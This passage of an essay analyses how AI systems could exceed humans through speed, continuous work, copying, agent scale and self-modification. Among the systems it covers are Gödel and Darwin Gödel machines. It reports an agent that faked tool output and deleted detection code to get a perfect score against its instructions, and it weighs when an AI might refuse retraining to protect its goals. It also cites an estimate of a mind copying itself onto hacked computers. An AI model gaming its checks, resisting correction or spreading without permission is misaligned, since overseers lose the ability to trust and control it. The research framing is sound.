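Hutter thinks the boundary is hard to draw. He considers what happens when an agent, its environment or both speed up. If both speed up equally, their interaction stays the same. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information before each action but has less time to think about it, like someone whose slow colleagues suddenly start replying at once. If only the agent speeds up, it gets less information for each hour of its own thinking but can reflect longer on every observation, so its decisions should improve. Hutter suspects this improvement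 has a limit, because an agent can only work out so much from a given amount of information.

A chess program that runs ten times as fast can examine more positions before its clock runs out, so it plays better moves, and a spectator would call it a stronger player. A noughts and crosses program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from more speed. Chalmers could accept all this and say that the faster chess program is as intelligent as the slower one but has more time. The disagreement seems to be largely about whether to measure intelligence with a deadline, which most real work has, or without one.

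Language models give some idea of how much extra thinking time can improve results. In the standard harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort. If Astra ran fast enough, it could do its maximum reasoning in the time its low setting now takes. But on the Artificial Analysis index, going from the second-highest setting to the highest doubled the time per task and added only two points.

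In a lecture at Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) argued that it is hard to relate speed itself to any advance in a program's intelligence. He said that recognising patterns needs a large memory that can be searched efficiently, and that engineers can always get more raw speed through parallelism. The second claim is too strong, because the parts of a program that must run in sequence limit how much parallelism can speed it up (Amdahl's law). His main point is more persuasive, since a better index can let a program skip most of its memory, while a faster processor would only do the needless searching sooner.

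One argument for treating quality of intelligence as a form of speed is that a person with enough paper and patience could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, so a sufficiently fast person could do anything such a program could. But someone has to come up with the program first, and a mind of ordinary ability might never think of it. The person could also follow its instructions without understanding the result. Bostrom believes a speed superintelligence could eventually create a quality superintelligence, but that would also depend on whether it can do the research.

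### A human-level mind at ten or a hundred times human speed

Working ten thousand times faster than a human is far beyond what measurements of present systems suggest for whole jobs. A speedup of ten or a hundred times is a more modest assumption, and is enough to make a large difference.

| | Human speed | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-hour week's thinking | 40 hours | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
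| Reading a 75,000-word book | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes | 3 minutes |
| A year's thinking | 1 year | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| Time to think while a colleague takes an hour to reply | 1 hour | 10 hours | 4 days |

Such a mind would do best at work that needs only thought and existing records. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine with the same ability, running a hundred times as fast, might have needed less than four weeks. It could audit a company's accounts overnight, or prepare for more than three hours during a two-minute pause in a negotiation. Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month each year.

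The benefit of speed depends heavily on which human the machine matches. A machine with the ability of the median adult that runs a hundred times as fast does a century of that adult's work each year. That would be very useful for processing insurance claims, but it probably wouldn't produce Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Speed therefore adds less under definitions of AGI that set a lower threshold for ability.

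The machine would also learn faster, at least from books. At a hundred times human speed, it could work through the reading and exercises of a three-year degree in 11 days. It would have to retain what it learned, which today's language models cannot do without outside notes. It could not gain a surgeon's experience as quickly, because patients would not arrive or recover any faster.

An AGI with a body would also be limited by how fast that body could move. If it thought a hundred times faster than a human, it would have the equivalent of 45 seconds to decide how to catch a falling teacup, but its arm would still have less than half a second to get there.

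An AGI that thought much faster than people would spend a lot of time waiting for them. If it asked a manager for approval at five in the afternoon and got an answer at nine the next morning, it would have had time for more than two months of thought. It might use that time to prepare for every answer the manager could give, or to elaborate a plan based on a mistake that a quick conversation would have corrected. Its owners could give it other work in the meantime, but only if it could work that long without losing interest or concentration. Vinge expected that a mind running a million times as fast as ours would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which it would experience as tens of thousands of years.

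## Working without sleep and in many copies

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. A machine that worked continuously at the same pace would do 4.2 times as much. Going without sleep accounts for a factor of only 1.5, since someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week. The remaining factor of 2.8 comes from working through the evenings, weekends and other waking hours that people spend away from work.

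An employer can cover all 168 hours of the week by hiring four or five people to work in shifts, but each of them has to hand over unfinished work to the next. The owner of a trained AI system can run it for longer or run more copies without training it again. If the work divides easily, one copy running all week does as much as 4.2 copies running 40 hours each.

### What sleep does, and whether a learning machine would need it

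Sleep affects memory as well as alertness. In 1924 John Jenkins and Karl Dallenbach taught two students lists of nonsense syllables and found that they remembered far more after several hours of sleep than after the same time awake. Neuroscientists later found that brain cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. A widely held explanation is that one part of the brain, the hippocampus, stores the day's events quickly and replays them during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually without overwriting older memories.

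Too little sleep also makes people worse at their work. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues reported that sleeping six hours or less a night for two weeks impaired people as much as going without sleep for up to two nights. The participants were largely unaware of the impairment.

A language model whose weights stay fixed has no new learning to consolidate, so it can do without sleep. Fixed weights are also why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage. A machine that kept learning on the job would face catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first. Replay seems to solve this problem in the brain.

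In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros and colleagues (2022) interrupted the training of small networks with offline periods. During these periods, the network received random input and adjusted its own connections, which recovered some of what it would otherwise have lost. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2025) proposes a similar phase for language models, in which a system moves recently learned information from its context into its weights, then "dreams" by training on examples it has generated itself.

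In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Lin, Snell and colleagues let a model use idle time to study the background to a problem before anyone asked a question about it. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computing to answer with the same accuracy. Its weights did not change, so this was more like preparation than sleep.

Even if a learning machine had to go offline to consolidate what it had learned, its owner wouldn't have to lose any working hours. If it needed eight hours offline for every sixteen hours of work, the owner could run three copies on staggered schedules, and two would always be working. The owner would pay for 50% more hardware, and each copy would learn the day's lessons a little late. A person can't do this because their memories are in only one brain.

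### Whether present systems tire

A language model's weights don't change during a ten-hour run, but its work can still get worse. Its context fills up, and models use long contexts less reliably than short ones. Its own mistakes can also mislead it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. They supplied the plan and all the necessary facts, so a model could go wrong only in carrying out the steps. Models made more mistakes when their context already contained earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before each answer greatly reduced it.

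The operator of an instance in this state can simply stop it and start a new one from the same weights, with a short summary of the work so far. This is much like restarting an upload from a rested copy, an idea Sotala credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. The new instance is free of the clutter but lacks any detail the summary left out.

A system that never got worse would still fail more often on longer jobs, because it would have more chances to make a mistake that it couldn't recover from. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, that the success of AI agents falls roughly as if they ran a constant risk of failure for each unit of a task's length. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools.) The formula is:

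chance of success = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *t* is the length of the job and *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *h* is 40 hours, the agent has a 25% chance of finishing an 80-hour job and a 6% chance of finishing a 160-hour one. For 99% reliability, its owner would have to limit it to jobs of about 35 minutes. Fatigue plays no part in this, since the risk of failure is the same in the last hour as in the first.

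### METR's time horizons

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines an AI agent's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

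A two-hour horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer steps.

METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2, about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

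The trouble was a shortage of long tasks, even after METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Once a model can do most of these, it fails too few to show where its success drops to 50%, and the estimate depends heavily on how the researchers fit the curve. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), for example, correcting one mistake in the method lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

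In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), that added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

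The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some of the people who attempted the tasks failed and some times are only estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

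Even an exact figure would apply only to the kind of task METR uses. Most of these tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. The November update included some that depend on judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse on these. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

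Results from inside AI companies are also much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. They therefore probably succeed half the time on tasks that take a person a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that agents reach that rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. A common method of predicting METR's results from other benchmarks gives figures 41 and 33 times as long.

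Part of this gap comes from how people measure the human time. METR's testers have to learn about each task from scratch, as a new employee would, while a researcher at OpenAI already knows the project. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, which would explain much, but not all, of the gap. The company figures are the better guide to how much work an AI system can supply, because they come from work that someone wanted done.

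### Copying a trained system

Sotala points out that a child takes nine months to gestate and another two or three decades to become productive, and that raising one to the age of 18 costs American parents more than $200,000. AI Impacts reprints Bostrom's observation that each new human is also born with no memory of what its parents learned. An AI company can make a new instance of a system by copying a file of weights onto another set of processors, and the copy immediately has every ability of the original.

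The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton attributes the ability to run many copies to the separation of software from hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he considers a computer that learns by exploiting the quirks of its own analogue circuits, as a brain does. It could use very little power, but no other machine could run what it had learned, so its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Another machine could learn some of it by imitating the first one's outputs, but this kind of education is "a slow and painful process". Digital computers use more energy, but exactly the same model can run on many of them.

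The number of copies depends on the available hardware. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a mind could run 12,000 copies of itself by hacking into other people's computers. He assumed that it was as good at hacking as the best criminals of the time, that personal computers had become a hundred times as powerful, and that each copy needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. If each copy needed a hundred times as much computing power, the mind could run only 120.

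Developers usually already have the hardware to run many copies of a model, because training it takes far more computing than running one copy. In *What will GPT 2030 look like* (2023), the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt uses this to estimate how much work future models could do. He starts with GPT-3, whose training used enough computing to generate 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens. He assumes that humans think at 380 words, or about 505 tokens, a minute. At that speed, the computing used to train GPT-3 could produce about 3,400 years of thinking.

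A developer can also copy a skill without copying the whole model. If engineers train one instance to do tax returns, they can save the changes to its weights and load them into every other instance of the same model. The changes will not work in a model with a different design. Bostrom similarly warned that exchanging memories requires a standard format, which he thought the first emulations of human brains would lack. Language models can also share skills more crudely, because one instance can write instructions in plain English that almost any other model can read.

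### Merging what separate copies have learned

Loading one instance's skills into a thousand others is routine, but combining what a thousand instances have each learned separately is harder. Hinton thinks digital minds have an enormous advantage here. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he describes copies that each see different data and compute changes to their weights. All the copies then adopt the average of those changes. If the model has a trillion connections, each exchange involves on the order of a trillion bits.

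People share knowledge mostly through language. Notes on a lecture by Hinton, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, put a sentence at about 100 bits. At that rate, conveying a trillion bits would take ten billion sentences, or nearly 1,600 years of speaking one every five seconds. In the lecture's example, 10,000 copies of a model each take a different course and average their changes, and every copy then has the knowledge from all the courses.

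The comparison exaggerates how much knowledge is transferred, because many of the weight changes that make up the trillion bits are tiny or redundant. A sentence can also be worth far more than 100 bits to someone who knows the context, as when "The bridge is closed" changes a driver's whole route.

Averaging does work in training, where it is standard practice. Suppose a weight is 1.00, and one copy calculates from its data that the weight should rise by 0.20, while another calculates that it should fall by 0.10. Both copies apply the average change, which sets the weight to 1.05, and continue with new data. They start every step with identical weights, so differences between them never build up.

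Copies that learned on their own for months would be much harder to merge. One copy might use a group of units for legal terms that another used for chemistry, and their average could be bad at both. Conflicting changes can also cancel out. Less frequent averaging can still work under controlled conditions. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind let eight groups of processors train separately for hundreds of steps at a time, and the result was as good as with constant averaging. But these groups were all learning to predict text, where every token has a correct answer, while a copy that has spent a month with a difficult client has no such answers to learn from.

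Steinhardt, who credits Hinton with the argument, estimates that a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed, which he counts as 2,500 years of learning per day. He argues that this learning would combine efficiently because developers already train on millions of examples at each step with little waste. However, a million people who each spend a day learning the violin do not add up to one violinist with 2,500 years of practice, because they would all have the same first lesson. Pooled learning should help most where copies meet different cases, such as rare diseases or unusual software faults, and much less with skills in which each lesson depends on the one before.

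Commercial language models don't pool their learning during use, because their weights stay fixed. Developers can train a later version on records of past use, which spreads the lessons to every copy of the new model. That takes much longer than the hourly exchange Bostrom imagined between a billion copies.

### Multiplying hours, speed and copies

Steinhardt forecast that a model in 2030 would think five times as fast as a human, with a range from half to twenty times as fast. He estimated that its training budget would be enough for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range from 400,000 to 10 million, and that the model could do this work in 2.4 months.

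His "years of work" are longer than an employee's because the calculation includes every minute of the year, or 8,760 hours of thought. At 40 hours a week, an employee would need about 7.6 million years to work as many hours as there are in 1.8 million of his.

Doing the work in 2.4 months, however, requires enough hardware to use the whole training budget in that time. Steinhardt elsewhere assumes that training could take up to 1.2 years, in which case the same hardware would also need 1.2 years to do the 1.8 million years of work.

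Steinhardt adds that an owner could run fewer copies to make each one faster. By his rule, one copy running 25 times as fast can replace 125 copies, so 1.8 million copies at five times human speed would become 14,400 at 125 times human speed. Each could do a year's thinking in three days. Steinhardt says that 360,000 agents could work at this speed, but under his own rule that many would need 25 times as much hardware.

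Some of his forecast has come true early. At 54 tokens per second, Astra already writes 6.4 times as fast as Steinhardt's figure for human thought, and Anthropic has had roughly 30,000 agents running at once. Multiplying this speed ratio by the number of agents and by the factor of 4.2 for continuous operation gives the naive estimate in the table below. The corrected estimate instead uses METR's observation that agents are several times as fast as people on whole tasks, taking "several" to mean three. It also counts only the 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete.

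| | Naive | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Hours, compared with a 40-hour week | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Speed, compared with a person | 6.4 | 3 |
| Share of tasks completed | 100% | 46% |
| Full-time workers per agent | 27 | 5.8 |
| Full-time workers for 30,000 agents | 806,000 | 174,000 |

The figures come from different companies and models, and nobody has shown that the 30,000 agents ran all week. But even the corrected estimate looks far too high compared with how much people value the work. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher now runs 5.7 agent workdays (eight hours of running time each) per calendar day, eleven times as many as in May. At three times human speed and a 46% success rate, this should be worth about eight days of human work per calendar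 day.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, the agents add about two-thirds of a person's work for each researcher, about a twelfth of what the calculation predicts. The question was hypothetical, and some researchers may have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, which would make the new ones seem less valuable. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Popular AI (2026), discussing an earlier figure in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that agent workdays measure how long agents run, not what they achieve.

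### Why more copies add less than their number suggests

Copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. In METR's tests on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand copies would do no better than one on the tasks it always failed. They would help with the mixed tasks, because if one attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success. But someone must be able to identify the successful attempt, which is easy for a program that has to pass a test but difficult for a research plan.

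The same problem affects copies that check each other's work. If five independent reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies with the same blind spot could all miss it once in five cases.

Some work also can't be divided. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand agents could do one each. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Extra copies help little with such work, as Amdahl's law predicts. Copies also have to keep track of one another. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs and 30,000 form about 450 million, so large groups need some kind of hierarchy. Even copies with a common goal, which Bostrom expected to avoid the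 rivalries of human organisations, can edit the same file in incompatible ways.

A suitable project can avoid most of these difficulties. The programmer Jarred Sumner ported 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, using about 50 workflows, which are scripted sequences of tasks for agents. Porting means rewriting a program to work in another language or environment. It suits many agents unusually well because they can work on different files and use the old program to see what the new one should do. It also meets two of Steinhardt's conditions for the work his model would affect most, because it can be split into parts or checked automatically and doesn't have to wait for expensive experiments.

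Human review would have been much slower. If a careful programmer can check 400 lines an hour, reading one day of that output would take more than 120 hours. Automated tests can replace much of this reading, but only for faults that someone thought to test for. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports that at OpenAI, work that agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person can check the output of at most ten people. By the naive estimate in the table, a single agent running all week would produce more than twice that much.

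Computing also costs money. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 agent workdays gives about $53 per hour of running time. The real figure is probably higher, because the 5.7 may be an average that heavy users pull up. At $53 an hour, 30,000 agents running day and night would cost $38 million a day, though a company that owns the model pays only for its hardware and electricity. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's rule that it pays to create copies until another one would cost more to run than it earns.

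Each additional researcher tends to add less than the one before, because several may pursue the same idea and the easiest discoveries come first. Economists often assume that research output grows with the number of researchers raised to some power below one. Under that assumption, a hundred times as many researchers would produce ten times as much if the power is 0.5, and about forty times as much if it is 0.8.

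No one knows the right number for AI agents. In November, METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

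## Redesigning itself

Aguirre claims, in a list of machine advantages, that an AI could modify itself faster and more deeply than any human can. This could mean that it changes itself faster than people can change their own brains, or that it improves itself faster than human engineers could improve it.

A machine can change its own design more easily than a person can. People change themselves by learning and practising, and drugs can alter their mood or attention for a few hours. But as Sotala notes, the core of the human brain has stayed the same while people built ever better technologies and institutions. Bostrom, in the list that AI Impacts reprints, says that the connections between neurons can change within days, but that much of the brain's architecture changes very slowly or not at all. He adds that software is easier to experiment with. In an emulated brain, for example, a researcher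 could add neurons to one region, or make them more excitable, and see what happened.

A machine is easier to change than a brain, but people already direct those changes. Under their direction, developers more than doubled the AGI Score between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Self-modification would speed up progress only if the machine improved itself faster than its engineers would have improved it.

It is much harder for the machine to outdo its engineers at redesigning it, because they have the same code and weights and can also test changes on copies. If the machine is only as able as one of its engineers, access to its own source code gives it no lead over them. It would be ahead only if it worked faster, for longer or in more copies. Self-modification in this sense is mostly the other machine advantages applied to AI research.

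One possible exception is a "codic cortex", a suggestion by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Sotala discusses. It would perceive programs as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see a blue object as blue in yellow or red light, and a mind with a codic cortex might see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing. Engineers can't give themselves such a sense, but they could try to build one into the machine, and nobody has shown that the machine would be better at building it than they are.

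### Five levels of change

Deeper changes to an AI system take longer and need more people to agree to them.

| What changes | What systems do now | Time for one change | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and notes | Agents write and revise their own notes | Seconds | Usually nobody, within limits the developer sets |
| Surrounding code (the harness) | Experimental agents rewrite their own tools and ways of working | Minutes to write, hours to test | An automatic test in experiments; human and AI reviewers in companies |
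| Weights | Experimental models write their own training data | Minutes for a small update, weeks or months to train a large model | An automatic test in experiments; the developer's staff for a released model |
| Training method and architecture | AI systems write code and run experiments for the next model | Often months, since someone has to train a model to see the full effect | The developer's staff |
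| Hardware | AI systems propose changes to chip designs | Years from design to working data centre | Chip designers and the companies that pay for the chips |

A system can change itself or build a successor. An agent that edits its notes is still the same agent. When developers use a model to help train the next one, the old model stays as it was, and the new one usually starts from random weights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. The company says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

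In many experiments that researchers call self-modification, the agent edits a copy of its code and the original stays unchanged, so these experiments also produce successors. A bad edit damages only the copy, which protects the developer.

### Changing only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most thorough design to date for a self-modifying machine. The program can rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help.

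The program starts with an ordinary problem-solver and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, the cost of each operation and whatever its designer knows about the environment. Its goal is to maximise its utility *u*, the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *t* is the present, *T* is the end of the machine's life and E is the expected value. The searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs about them until it proves that making one of the rewrites now would give a higher *u* than leaving the code unchanged. The machine then makes that rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

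Before the machine rewrites its code, it must prove that doing so is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, because it might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a change globally optimal, given the axioms and the limits on computing.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore any helpful rewrite that it can't prove is helpful. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be about helpful rewrites. Even when a proof exists, a real machine would often run out of time long before finding it. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, but engineers constantly adopt changes that they can't prove will help, because the changes did well in tests.

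*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which seems certain to help a programming agent but might confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying model. It is hard to see which axioms could settle that in advance. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no version of the idea was feasible until powerful language-model agents appeared. The practical versions do not require a proof that a change will help.

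### Whether a machine would want to change

A Gödel machine judges every rewrite by the goals it has at the time. Sotala writes that a mind without such a safeguard might alter itself so that it only seems to be achieving its goals, which researchers call wireheading. An upload grieving for its friends could give itself the delusion that they were still alive, and would then not want to undo the change. A mind could also accidentally make itself worse at pursuing its original goals.

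An AI might avoid redesigning itself if it foresaw that its goals could change. For example, if it wants to eradicate malaria, retraining might leave it more capable but indifferent to malaria, which would be a bad outcome by its present goal. Sotala suggests that it could try to prove that the change leaves its goals intact, or test modified copies intensively first. Both checks take time, and engineers who care less about preserving the AI's goals could skip them, so an AI with firm goals might redesign itself more slowly than engineers would redesign it.

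This is a reason for caution, but not always for refusal. If retraining would double the AI's effectiveness but carries a 10% chance that it loses interest in malaria, it can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 times as much progress by going ahead. It should refuse only if the risk is above 50%, or if it could reduce the risk by waiting without losing much progress. It should accept less risk if the new version might work against the old goal. The argument also assumes a system with lasting goals that it considers when making plans. Even for such a system, switching to a better file editor is much less likely to change its goals than retraining its weights.

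### Changing whatever passes a test

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the harness of a programming agent and keeps changes on the evidence of test results. Zhang and colleagues started with one simple agent, which consisted of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a basic file editor. They then repeated the following steps 80 times:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another language model reads the records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
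3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, and goes on to more if it does well enough.
5. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few offspring. Each agent gets a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

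Here *a* is the share of tasks an agent solves and *n* is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves half the tasks and has nine such offspring has a weight of 0.05. An agent that solves a fifth of the tasks and has no offspring is almost as likely to be the next parent, with a weight of 0.047. This gives mediocre agents a chance to produce better descendants. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents.

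The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix real bugs in open-source software. The other was Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
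| Starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the fourth row is the best test of self-improvement, because the agents that make the changes never get better. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full method. At most, the other 11 points came from agents becoming better at modifying agents, and the comparison was not quite even, since a run cost about $10,000 for this version and $22,000 for the full method. The archive made a larger difference. Nearly half the agents that the full method produced could no longer edit code properly, so a system that kept only one copy of itself would often have been stuck with a broken one.

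The best agent could replace a specific piece of text in a file, whereas its ancestor had rewritten the whole file. It also tried again if its first answer changed only the tests and not the program. Both changes are sensible, ordinary engineering ideas, and the resulting agent was about as good as one designed by people. OpenHands, the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, and commercial agents did better.

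A run took about two weeks and produced two agents at a time, so each change took a little over eight hours. A human programmer could probably write the new file-editing tool in an afternoon, but the program produced it without a person having to suggest the idea.

The gains carried over to other models and tests, but unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the starting harness scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini, the evolved harness scored 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely above the starting harness's 35.6%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench doubled the starting score on Polyglot, while the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score by only 4.5 points.

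An agent can also improve its score without improving at the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool's output instead of using the tool. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for agents that would stop doing this, and detected it by searching for special markers in the text. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found this kind of cheating more common when the code was visible. People discovered the deletion by reading the code, which gets harder as changes become more numerous and complicated.

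Later models have made some of this work unnecessary. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit to near-perfect scores on SWE-bench in two years. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models can do well on such tests with simpler harnesses, but they still expect difficult work to need external memory and advanced tools. The agent's weights never changed in this experiment, so it could use only the abilities those weights already provided.

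### Changing the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit the step that decided what to improve. Its designers had written the instructions for that step, and they wrote them for programming. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the step part of the program that an agent can rewrite. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which modifies both the task agent and itself.

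This version did about as well at programming as the old one and could also improve at other work. In one task, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Their score rose from 0% to 71% over 100 rounds, while a human-designed reviewer scored 63%. The 0% is misleading because the starting agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. In another task, agents wrote reward functions, which are formulas for scoring a simulated robot's behaviour as it learns. They practised writing rewards for walking, then were tested on writing rewards for getting the robot's body as high as possible. The evolved agents nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas agents from a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often made it stand tall.

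On the prediction and robot tasks combined, the hyperagents did slightly better than the hand-adapted system, but the differences were not statistically significant. With the hyperagents, the researchers did not have to adapt the system to each new field by hand.

To test whether the agents had become better at improving agents, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a good grader. The original meta agent's best grader typically scored 0%, while the evolved one produced a grader that scored 63%. When the researchers moved only the evolved meta agent, without the evolved task agent, its grader scored 62%, so nearly all the benefit came from a better method of making changes.

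Much of that method was record-keeping. The meta agents had written themselves a program for tracking scores and a memory for storing conclusions. In one entry, an agent noted that an earlier version had been too harsh on papers and that a later one had over-corrected, accepting 94% of them, and then planned a version in between.

The advantage was much smaller when the original agents could also rewrite their meta agents. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with the evolved method reached 64% at grading, and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience gave the first group a head start, but the experiment doesn't establish that it improved their final performance. Zhang and colleagues also say they haven't shown self-accelerating improvement, in which such gains would compound. People still chose the tasks, the scoring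 and the rule for selecting parents, and the underlying models stayed frozen.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other systems based on the same idea. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, because an agent with a modest score may produce excellent ones. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem, with no separate period of evolution beforehand.

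### Changing the weights

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a language model helps change its own weights. The model writes a "self-edit", which specifies new training data and sometimes settings such as how strongly to adjust the weights. Given a passage about a volcano, for example, it might list statements that follow from the passage. A program then trains the model on the self-edit and tests the result. Self-edits that lead to higher scores earn a reward, so over many rounds the model learns to write better ones.

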